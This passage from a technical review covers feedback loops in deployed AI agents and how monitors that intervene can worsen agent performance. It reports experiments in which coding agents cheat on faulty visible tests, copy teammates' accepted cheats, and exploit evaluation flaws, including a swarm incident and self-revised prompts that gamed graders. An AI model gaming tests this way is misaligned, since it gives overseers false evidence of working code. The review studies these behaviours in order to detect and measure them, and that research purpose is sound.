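Farina and Perdomo's argument for mixtures extends to several learners. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, then after many rounds none of them could have done much better on the data it actually received by using a single fixed model throughout. This resembles a coarse correlated equilibrium in game theory. The result requires no assumption about how the world or the other learners respond, but the earlier conditions on the loss still apply. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole history, so the models may cycle indefinitely.

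Potential games rule out some of this circling. In a potential game, there is a single function Φ such that whenever one player switches, the change in that player's loss equals the change in Φ. Suppose that ten agents each choose one of two servers, and an agent's delay equals the number of agents on its server. Let Φ be the sum 1 + 2 + … + n for each server, added together, where n is the number of agents on that server. With eight agents on one server and two on the other, Φ is 36 + 3 = 39. If one agent moves to the less busy server, its delay falls from 8 to 3 and Φ falls from 39 to 34, a drop of 5 in both. If agents switch one at a time, and only when they gain, they must eventually stop, because Φ cannot fall forever. In this example, they stop with five agents on each server. Hide and seek has no such function, because each move by one player gives the other a reason to move again.

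A Markov game extends this setting to sequences of actions that change a shared state, and a performative Markov game also lets the deployed policies change the rewards and transition probabilities. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025), Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues proved that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment does not respond too strongly to the deployed policies. Agents that each improve only their own policy get close to such an equilibrium, with an extra error due to the environment's response. Without such limits on the response, the survival chain remains an obstacle, since a game with one agent is a special case.

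Like a stable model, an equilibrium can be unsafe, for example if agents that compete on speed all skip a safety check.

### Cheating in teams of agents

The coding agents that Vaid studied did not retrain or minimize a loss, so these theorems don't apply to them directly. But much of what the agents read was other agents' work, and the experiments measured how strongly they responded to it. The 17 experiments were preregistered and included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

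Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams during the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it. Seeing an accepted cheat then raised the rate to the 94% reported earlier.

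Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase came from the first instance of cheating. In the earlier example of skipped checks, the rate grew only if it started above 23%, and lower rates faded away. These models show no sign of such a threshold, because they responded most strongly when cheating was still rare.

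The label on a cheat affected how often agents copied it, but seeing a cheat led some agents to copy it even without approval. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. One likely reason is that the cheat showed the agents how to pass the faulty test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

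Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, and 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

### Does the spread have a threshold?

Let R be the average number of additional agents that cheat in the next round because one agent cheated in this one. If s is the share of agents that would cheat anyway, then while cheating is rare its share x follows

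x(next) = s + Rx.

This is the one-parameter loop again, with R as the feedback strength. With s = 2%, cheating levels off at 4% when R = 0.5 and at 20% when R = 0.9. If R is above 1, cheating grows until there are few honest agents left to influence.

Vaid came closest to measuring this with 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents with none.

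On average, about 4.5 of an agent's six neighbours were not planted. If one cheating neighbour raises an agent's chance of cheating by 42 percentage points, a quick estimate is that each cheater produces about 1.9 more (4.5 × 0.42), which would put R well above 1.

But the estimate is unreliable, because much of the cheating was not copied from neighbours. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted, so the initial 11% amounts to about 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so on average at least 15 of those 21 cheated without seeing a cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while no agents with an empty record cheated. Failure may have started many of the chains that look like copying.

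The comparison between 44% and 2% also mixes different problems. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though their networks also had a planted cheater. Most of these agents had no cheating neighbour, which lowers the 2% figure, while the 44% comes entirely from the problem on which agents were prone to cheat. R may be above 1 for one task and practically zero for another.

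The networks ran for only four rounds after the first cheat, so they also don't show where cheating levels off. Every network had a cheater that never stopped, so none could show whether a single cheat dies out, and the number of neighbours did not vary. Researchers could look for a threshold by planting a cheater for one round only, giving agents two, four or eight neighbours, and comparing each network with one that had no planted cheater. Warnings from the honest agents would be worth including because they may have brought R below 1. After three rounds, cheating was at 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

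Evidence from outside these experiments is mixed. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind swarm of 100 agents that worked on 71 open problems and could see every successful submission in a shared library. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through the library and later through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others reported it. In another incident, agents picked up exploits from a shared message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the number of readers who cheated would overstate the board's influence.

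In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied or removed the cheat. This fits the behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's teams. However, Vaid cites Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating can also carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

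Retraining could preserve more than the notes did, but Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in training data would do lasting harm. On problems like these, every correct solution fails the visible tests, so a developer who trained only on accepted work would keep no correct solutions. If one task in a hundred had a faulty test, the cheats might make up less than 1% of the training set and be easy to overlook, but they would still be most of the examples of what to do when a test is wrong.

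## Measuring how strongly an agent affects its own inputs

The estimate of how fast cheating spreads through Vaid's networks was unreliable because many agents cheated without having seen a cheat. To measure feedback properly, developers have to deliberately change an agent's behaviour and observe how its later inputs change. They need to know how much those inputs change when the policy changes slightly, and how often the loop enters the unsafe region.

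Suppose θ is the share of tasks in which a coding agent skips the full test suite, and m(θ) is the average number of failing tests it finds at the start of its next task. The slope of m measures how strongly the agent's later inputs respond to its skipping. If a measured feature changes by at most one unit when a data point moves by one unit, the slope of its average cannot exceed the sensitivity ε. A measured slope therefore gives a lower limit on ε but no upper limit, since some other feature might respond more strongly.

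This slope leaves out the other half of the loop, which is how the agent's behaviour responds to its inputs. Sinha and colleagues measured that response by planting mistakes in a model's history. If m has a slope of 0.4, and each extra failing test makes the agent 50 percentage points more likely to skip the suite, the whole loop has a slope of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

### Why ordinary logs are not enough

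A search engine may display results more prominently when it labels them as news. Those results then attract more clicks, which makes them look even more like news. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) uses this example to show why correlations in logs don't reveal feedback. Today's and tomorrow's predictions for the same page are usually similar, so they would correlate even if the engine had no influence on clicks.

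Their solution is to add a small random number to each prediction before the search engine uses it, and then check whether later predictions depend on that number. Only feedback can connect the two, and engineers don't need to know in advance which path it takes. (The regression on eight-turn conversations, described earlier, had no random changes to work with.) In the simplest version, the standard error of the estimated slope is

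(standard deviation of later predictions) / (standard deviation of added noise × √n),

where n is the number of predictions. Doubling the noise saves three quarters of the data, but as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out, it also makes the predictions in use less accurate. Wager and colleagues tried the method on about 100,000 records from a working search engine. It recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, but they had simulated that feedback themselves.

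### Comparing two policies

An agent produces text and commands, so adding a random number to its output rarely makes sense. Developers could instead run two slightly different policies, θ and θ + δ, in matched environments, and compare what each later receives. Applying the method to agents in this way is an inference, because Wager and colleagues studied only predictions. With n runs of each policy, the estimated slope is the difference between the two averages divided by δ. If single runs vary with standard deviation σ, and the runs are independent, the number needed for a standard error of SE is

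n = 2σ²/(δ² × SE²) runs per policy.

If σ = 1, estimating the slope with SE = 0.05 requires 80,000 runs per policy for a policy change of 0.1, and 3,200 for a change of 0.5. An SE of 0.05 is precise enough to place a slope of 0.4 between about 0.3 and 0.5.

When feedback passes through memory, each run has to be a whole sequence of tasks, because tasks that share a memory are not independent. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in such loops for seven methods that agents use to revise their own prompts, skills, memories or harnesses. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, repeated evaluations of the same revision gave scores with a standard deviation of up to 4.5 percentage points. Across the four benchmarks they studied, repeating the whole revision process added a standard deviation of 0 to 12.3 points.

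Zeng and colleagues calculated that detecting a 3.4-point difference between two methods on Terminal-Bench takes about 23 complete runs of each, and that detecting a 1.2-point difference takes 181. Published improvements are typically this small. Yet of the 171 published results they examined, only 6 averaged over more than one run. An experiment on feedback that used one run per policy would also have too few runs to detect small differences.

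### Matching the environments

If both policies start from the same project, differences between projects cannot distort the comparison. *Planarian* (2026) presents software that makes this practical by saving an agent's environment, including remote services, between tool calls and creating separate copies that continue independently. Restoring an environment does not reset the agent's context, so the experimenters would have to do that as well.

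For a valid comparison, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) requires both policies to start from the same restored copy, which researchers should test to confirm that it behaves like the original run. They must also separate changes to what the agent reads from changes to the world. For example, if an agent writes a faulty function and researchers delete the mistake from its history but leave the faulty file in place, they create a situation that would never arise naturally. To measure the mistake's total effect, they have to make the copies before the mistake happens.

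Restarting a run may itself change the outcome, so *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes a placebo. It replaces one of the agent's actions and lets the run continue five times. As the placebo, it also replays the original action five times through the same procedure. Five runs of each are too few to judge a single action, because the standard error of the difference in success rates can reach 32 percentage points. Averages over many actions are more reliable.

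Matching can also reduce the number of runs needed. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of r, the number is multiplied by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce 80,000 runs per policy to 8,000. Researchers sometimes try to raise the correlation by giving both runs the same random numbers, but *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) includes a counterexample in which this does not reduce the noise.

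Two runs of a coding agent on the same task are unlikely to stay closely matched for long. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs and found that repeated runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical trials, and it still varied at a setting that should in theory remove randomness. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores.

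A copied environment also leaves out the people who react to the agent. It can show how skipped tests affect later code, but not whether reviewers become less careful as they come to trust the agent. Measuring that requires a live trial in which the two policies have separate projects and memories. If they share a memory, each policy changes the other's inputs, and the comparison underestimates the effect.

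### How far to change the policy

A larger policy change needs fewer runs, but whether it is safer depends on how harm grows with the size of the change, δ. Suppose each run causes kδ extra unsafe events. A change of 0.1 then causes 8,000k of them over 80,000 runs, and a change of 0.5 causes 1,600k over 3,200 runs. The larger change does less total harm because its trial is much shorter. If unsafe events instead begin only when the change exceeds 0.3, the smaller change causes none and the larger one may cause many.

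Large changes also give misleading slopes when the response is curved. In the earlier example of skipped checks, the true slope at θ = 0.20 is about 2.1. Comparing 0.20 with 0.30 gives 2.1, but comparing it with 0.70 gives only 1.5. Even the smaller change would be dangerous in a live system that retrains on the results, because it crosses the boundary at about 0.23.

It therefore seems sensible to begin with small changes in a copied environment, increase them in stages, and keep the results out of the agent's memory and training data. Developers should set the largest permitted change before seeing any results. This advice is also an inference, and it helps only with harms that a copy can reproduce.

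### How early errors affect later rounds

Retraining brings in another source of error. A model fitted to a limited sample is always slightly wrong, and deploying it shifts the data for the next round. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how these errors build up. For a model with one parameter, let g be the slope of the retraining map G, Σ the variance due to sampling in one round, and V the total variance of the estimate. Then

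V(next) = g²V + Σ.

If g is constant and between −1 and 1, V approaches Σ/(1 − g²), which is 1.33Σ when g = 0.5 and 5.3Σ when g = 0.9. Developers who consider only the latest sample will therefore be overconfident, especially when feedback is strong.

Gao and colleagues showed this in a simulated lending market with g of about 0.57. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Intervals that ignored inherited errors contained the value being estimated in 88.8% of cases, compared with 94.7% for intervals that accounted for them.

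Developers need to know g to calculate these intervals. Gao and colleagues obtain it from the score, which measures how quickly the logarithm of each data point's probability changes with θ. With squared error and one parameter, g is the covariance between the data and the score. If higher values become more likely as θ rises, g is positive and retraining pushes θ higher still.

When the score is unknown, Gao and colleagues estimate it by score matching, which trains a model to match the true score as closely as possible. Because they can't compare the two directly, they rewrite the unknown part of the error as the change in an average, which they can measure by deploying slightly altered policies. Each parameter needs its own altered policy, so the method is practical for a handful of parameters but not for billions of weights.

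If the size of the alteration, η, is too small, sampling noise hides the effect, and if it is too large, curvature distorts the slope. Balancing these two errors in the error bound means shrinking η in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving η takes 16 times as much data. In the lending simulation, a general polynomial model of the score brought coverage to between 93.2% and 93.7%. A model that included the correct formula reached about 94.6%, but developers would rarely know that formula.

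Developers could also use the score to estimate the slope of the unsafe rate, by averaging it over all the data and counting points outside the unsafe region as zero. This follows from the definition of the score, but Gao and colleagues did not test it. The score would also have to be accurate for rare events, where there is little data to learn from.

### The router experiment

Of Gao and colleagues' experiments, the one closest to a working language-model system used a router, a small model that selects how a larger one should answer. The larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a fast mode and a slow mode. For each question, the router picked a mode at random five times, with probabilities that depended on the question. The mode that produced the best answer, judged by correctness minus a small penalty for length, counted as the right choice. The router then trained on those choices. When it picked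 the slow mode more often, that mode had more chances to produce the best answer, so the router influenced its own training data.

Each round used 10,000 questions, and Gao and colleagues repeated the whole experiment 10,000 times. The table shows how often a 95% confidence region contained the performatively stable router.

| Method | Coverage of the stable router |
|---|---|
| One round of training | 84.9% |
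| 55 rounds, ignoring inherited errors | 98.6% |
| 55 rounds, including inherited errors | 98.6% |

The first router's region covered its own target, the best router for the initial data, in 95.3% of cases. The region missed the stable router more often because a single round is not enough to determine where retraining will end up. Coverage after 55 rounds exceeded 95% because the researchers enlarged the regions to allow for any remaining distance from the stable router.

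Including inherited errors added less than half a percent to the variance, because the feedback was weak, with a slope of about 0.07. At the stable point, the router chose the slow mode 53% of the time, up from 50% at the start. The questions and stored answers never changed, so the experiment left out most of the ways an agent can alter its environment.

Gao and colleagues knew the probability of every choice, so they could calculate the score exactly without perturbing the router or using score matching. The same calculation may work for an agent that samples its commands, if the software records each command's probability. It would capture feedback that depends only on the commands themselves, but would miss the effect of reviewers relaxing if they came to trust the agent. The estimate would also become noisier as runs get longer.

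### Separating self-caused and outside change

An agent's inputs can change because of its own actions or because someone updates a library, hires new reviewers or sends it harder tasks. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both causes in

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is its share of the data. The outside share multiplies the feedback strength by 1 − α, so a loop with ρ = 1.2 has an effective strength of only 0.9 when α = 0.25. Retraining then follows a stable point that moves as the outside data change.

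Comparing inputs before and after a policy change mixes the effect of the policy with any outside change over the same period. Suppose a share α = 0.25 of the data comes from outside, and the rest responds to the policy parameter θ with a slope of 0.5. Developers raise θ by 0.1 while the outside average rises by 0.2. The policy change adds 0.0375 to the average input and the outside change adds 0.05, so a before-and-after comparison gives a slope of 0.875 instead of the correct 0.375.

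Running both policies at the same time removes this error, because the outside change affects both equally. Lee and Zrnic suggest a similar design to search for the performatively optimal model, splitting the population in half and deploying a slightly different model to each half. In the example, the difference between the halves gives (1 − α) × 0.5 = 0.375. For squared error, this product determines whether retraining settles, though it does not reveal α itself.

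Even a perfect experiment may not divide a change neatly into self-caused and outside parts. In the loop with an effective strength of 0.9, raising the outside average by one unit raises the stable prediction by 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 units. Without feedback, the prediction would have risen by only 0.25 units, so feedback made the effect of an outside cause ten times as large.

Where experiments are impossible, the pattern of change may offer clues to its cause. In simulations reported in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026), different causes of drift produced different patterns in the data and in the model's predictions.

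### A detector for data streams

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed a test for feedback in a stream of cases, such as loan applications. Their detector, CheckerBoard, works as follows:

1. It divides the range of one feature into regions and gives every case in a region the same label, whatever the usual model would predict.
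2. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the labels between regions.
3. It measures whether each type of case becomes more or less common within each period, and tests whether the change depends on the label.

Outside changes are unlikely to follow the swaps, so a consistent relationship with the swaps points to feedback. In simulations with 100,000 cases, longer periods made feedback easier to detect. The detector also worked despite most outside changes, unless they happened more often than the swaps. It raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of trials without feedback. The paper describes this as low, but the statistical test used a 1% threshold, so a rate near 20% is much too high.

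They compared CheckerBoard with two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which here tracked the input feature, did better than CheckerBoard when paired with a simple classifier that caused feedback, but it can't distinguish feedback from outside change. DDM, which signals drift when error rises, never detected the feedback, because feedback can lower a model's error rate.

CheckerBoard performed well on data about water quality and loans, but failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. Gower-Winter and colleagues had to add the feedback to all three datasets themselves. A real deployment would have to mislabel some cases on purpose, which they acknowledge may be infeasible or unethical.

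A coding team could apply the same idea to a harmless choice. For example, the agent could write its notes in one of two equally good formats, with each project's format switching every week. If later code changes when the format does, the notes are influencing it. This method is untested, and it would show only that feedback exists through the notes. Alternating between safe and unsafe behaviour would be acceptable only in a copy of the environment.

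### What to log

These methods need information that ordinary logs may not contain. The table lists what each kind of record would let developers do. It is inferred from what the methods need, since none of these papers tested such a log on a tool-using agent.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Versions of the weights, prompt, memory and harness | Identify which policy produced each run |
| Random assignments and the probability of each sampled action | Separate causes from correlations and calculate the score |
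| Who last changed each file or note the agent reads | Trace inputs back to the agent, to other agents or to people |
| Environment snapshots | Start matched runs from the same state |
| All runs, including rejected and uneventful ones | Calculate rates instead of only counting incidents |
| Dates of changes to tools, tasks and reviewers | Identify likely outside causes |

Developers should also record what the agent does after it reads each input. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that a step may have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent chooses later. According to the paper, no known monitoring tool records everything needed to calculate this total effect.

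The share of inputs that an agent wrote itself is a poor substitute for the slope. An agent might read thousands of lines of its own code without changing its behaviour, while a single wrong note could affect every task. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) offers a better measure of how actions affect the environment. This measure, empowerment, is the amount of information that an agent's present action carries about future states, given the current state. The paper estimates it from text records, and in simple games the estimates had correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. But high empowerment also tends to accompany good performance, and empowerment does not measure whether the changed environment later alters the agent's behaviour.

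### Watching the level as well as the change

In an earlier example, an agent disabled tests in a growing share of its runs. That share, θ, was measured in percent and followed the rule θ(next) = 1 + 0.5θ, and any rate above 1.6% was unsafe. Suppose the agent's developers have one alarm for changes of more than 0.3 percentage points per round and another for rates above 1.6%.

| Round | Rate | Change | Change alarm | Level alarm |
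|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 | On | Off |
| 2 | 1.50% | 0.50 | On | Off |
| 3 | 1.75% | 0.25 | Off | On |
| 4 | 1.88% | 0.13 | Off | On |
| 5 | 1.94% | 0.06 | Off | On |

The change alarm switches off just as the agent enters the unsafe region. CheckerBoard has a related weakness. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that it has to detect feedback before the model reaches a stable state, because after that the inputs stop changing and there is no drift to detect.

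A level alarm stays on at an unsafe plateau, but it gives no advance warning. If developers have measured the slope b, they can combine it with the change to predict where a linear loop will settle:

plateau = current rate + latest change × b/(1 − b).

After the first round, this gives a predicted plateau of 1 + 1 × 0.5/0.5 = 2%, two rounds before the agent crosses the limit. If the estimate of b has a standard error of 0.05, the predicted plateau lies between about 1.7% and 2.5%, and that whole range is unsafe. A loop with several possible plateaus would need more than one slope.

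Measuring the level also takes many runs. Developers need about 6,600 independent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that a true rate of 2% is above the 1.6% limit, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. They need about 3,000 runs with no unsafe cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

The level has to come from a measure that the loop cannot change. Zeng and colleagues examined large improvements that agents seemed to have made by revising their own instructions. In many cases, a single added sentence accounted for most of the gain, often by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. Developers who watched only the original scores would have seen steady progress, but the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8 once the researchers repaired the faulty evaluations.

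For an agent, a suitable reference might be a fixed set of test tasks, with the results kept out of its memory and training data. Developers should compare each version with the version they first approved, because ten increases of 0.2 points would each be too small to trigger the change alarm but would add up to 2 points. Fixed tasks can become outdated, so people should also check a random sample of the agent's current work against criteria set in advance. Both recommendations are inferred from evidence on other systems. If someone corrects the agent because of an alarm, the correction becomes part of the feedback loop, so developers should log it too.

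## Monitors that change the behaviour they watch

A monitor that only records an agent's runs leaves them unchanged. If it also warns the agent, undoes an action or stops the run, its output becomes one of the agent's inputs, and its forecast can change the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a coding agent may abandon a correct fix because a monitor warned that the run was likely to fail. Tests on recorded runs cannot reveal this effect, because nobody acted on the monitor's forecasts in those runs.

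### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic, which reads an agent's run so far and estimates the probability that the task will fail. On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success about 94% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

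When the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%, the software intervened, up to three times per task. It used either rollback, which undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or a warning, which left the action in place and told the agent to reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested both with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities corrected for overconfidence, which made four versions. The table shows the share of tasks solved on HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), GAIA and ALFWorld.

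| Benchmark | Agent's model | No intervention | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
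| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% | 16.6% |

Even the best version lowered MiniMax-M2.1's performance by about 26 percentage points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the smaller losses there could be due to chance.

On HotPotQA, all the harm came from tasks that the agent would otherwise have solved within its first two steps. In one case, the agent immediately identified the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, so the agent began to search, and the search triggered further interventions until the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 left 46% of HotPotQA tasks unanswered, up from 3%.

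The timing of the interventions mattered less than whether they happened at all. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B solved 51% of tasks with the critic and 49% when the software intervened equally often at random. No alarm threshold between 40% and 90% brought its success rate back to 57%. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53%, but the same restriction on ALFWorld made rollback harmful, lowering success from 5.8% to 4.3%.

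### When intervention pays

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention. Let r be the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervention then gains p·r of all tasks and loses (1 − p)·d, so the success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p(r + d) > d, which gives the rule

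p > d/(r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates for Qwen-3-8B in a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks. They found r = 12% and d = 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the pilot tasks, which is above the threshold, so the rule favoured intervention. The full test did show a gain.

The rule is only arithmetic on r and d, so it can predict later results only if both stay the same after the pilot. In the full test, where the agent failed 94% of tasks, the pilot's rates would have implied a gain of 8 points instead of 2.8. At HotPotQA's failure rate of 43%, the same rates would have implied a loss of 27 points, far more than Qwen-3-8B lost there. Developers therefore need to measure r and d separately for each agent and kind of task.

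Two unassisted runs of the same task can also end differently, so some apparent recoveries and disruptions would have happened anyway. This noise increases both r and d, but on average it cancels out of the difference between gains and losses.

A better critic would have helped only a little. If the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, d would have been zero, and the success rate on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish two attempts and always choosing the better one would have added 7 to 11 points, though that requires a perfect judge.

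### When a missed failure is dangerous

The experiments counted solved tasks, and an agent can solve a task unsafely. To apply the rule to safety, let p be the share of runs that would cause harm without intervention, r the share of those that intervention makes harmless, and d the share of harmless runs that it spoils. If a harmful run costs k times as much as a spoiled one, intervention pays when k·p·r > (1 − p)·d, or

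p > d/(kr + d).

The table keeps r = 12% and d = 56% purely for illustration, since nobody has measured these rates for harmful runs.

| Cost of a harmful run relative to a spoiled one (k) | Intervention pays if harmful runs exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

A high cost of harm therefore seems to justify intervening even when harm is rare. But this assumes that a spoiled run is merely unfinished, whereas stopping an agent at the wrong moment can itself cause harm. Let u be the share of harmless runs that intervention makes harmful. However large k is, intervention can then pay only if

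p > u/(r + u).

Suppose intervention prevents harm in 12% of the runs that would have been harmful (r) and causes harm in 1% of the runs that would have been harmless (u). Intervention then reduces the total number of harmful runs only if more than 7.7% of runs would have been harmful without it. If 2% would have been, intervening in 10,000 runs would prevent 24 harmful runs and cause 98.

### The value of acting on an alarm

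Two runs with the same risk of failure may need different responses. Opening the wrong file, an example from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), may be easy to reverse, while overwriting the only backup may be impossible to undo. The paper defines the advantage of an intervention i, given the history h, as

A(h) = E[U | do i, h] − E[U | continue, h],

where E denotes an expected value and U measures how well the task turns out. Intervening makes sense when this advantage exceeds the cost of the intervention. A failure score covers only what happens if the agent continues.

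In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and compared the results of continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 70%, calling the expert was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Correcting the probabilities for overconfidence cannot separate these cases, because it leaves their order unchanged. Training the same kind of predictor on the value of the expert's help, instead of on failure, reduced the average shortfall relative to the best option from 0.51 to 0.09.

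In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained on the results of each option handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The first controller's advantage was small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only available help was having the same model check its answer.

False alarms can outweigh the benefit of a monitor that catches every failure immediately. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that stop and restart a simulated robot arm. One robot failed 13.7% of its attempts, always by running out of time. Under the paper's assumptions, stopping a doomed attempt immediately saves time equal to 0.23 resets, while a false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.1 to 1.3 resets because the robot has to repeat an attempt that would have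 succeeded. There are 6.3 successes for every failure, so the savings disappear if about 3% of successful attempts trigger an alarm. A real monitor had a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, and its correct alarms came on average after 133 of the 220 available steps.

The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on detection and timing, but in 15 comparisons none was shown to be better than never intervening. The simulation left out physical damage, which could justify more false alarms. The available response also mattered. Only 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a moment when continuing had a good chance of success, and that number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery manoeuvre was also an option.

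More specific help can work well. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks for problems such as invalid commands and repeated actions, and gives the agent a few lessons about any it finds. To test this guidance, they copied 200 runs at the point of intervention and continued each with and without help. The helped copy scored higher in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101. On WebShop, the full system raised the average reward from 0.17 to 0.47, but intervening without checking whether the agent needed help lowered it to 0.14.

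These results are consistent with the rule, because the unassisted agents did poorly on all four of Sentry's benchmarks and had many failures to recover. Detailed advice alone is also not enough. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written for each case, Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below 57%, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

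### Hard tasks or failing runs

A high AUROC may show only that a monitor separates hard tasks from easy ones. Suppose an agent solves one bug in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A monitor that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. But all attempts at the same bug get the same score, so the score cannot predict which of them will fail, and the AUROC within each task is 0.5.

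*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. More than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC involved different tasks or different models. On one dataset, a score based only on past failure rates reached an AUROC of 0.945. In comparisons between runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that read the first few steps mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

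The signal became stronger later in a run, when less time remained to act on it. It was also clearer for weaker agents. Across 17 models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so predicting failures may get harder as agents improve.

In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) separated three causes of failure because each calls for a different response. A hard issue may need a person, and a weak model may need replacing. Retrying helps most after a bad run, in which the model fails on something it can usually solve. They analysed 3,492 runs by seven models on 500 software issues. A difficulty score based on other models' failures had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.62 to 0.63 for predictors based on the run itself. Adding those predictors to the difficulty score and the model's identity did not measurably improve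 the results.

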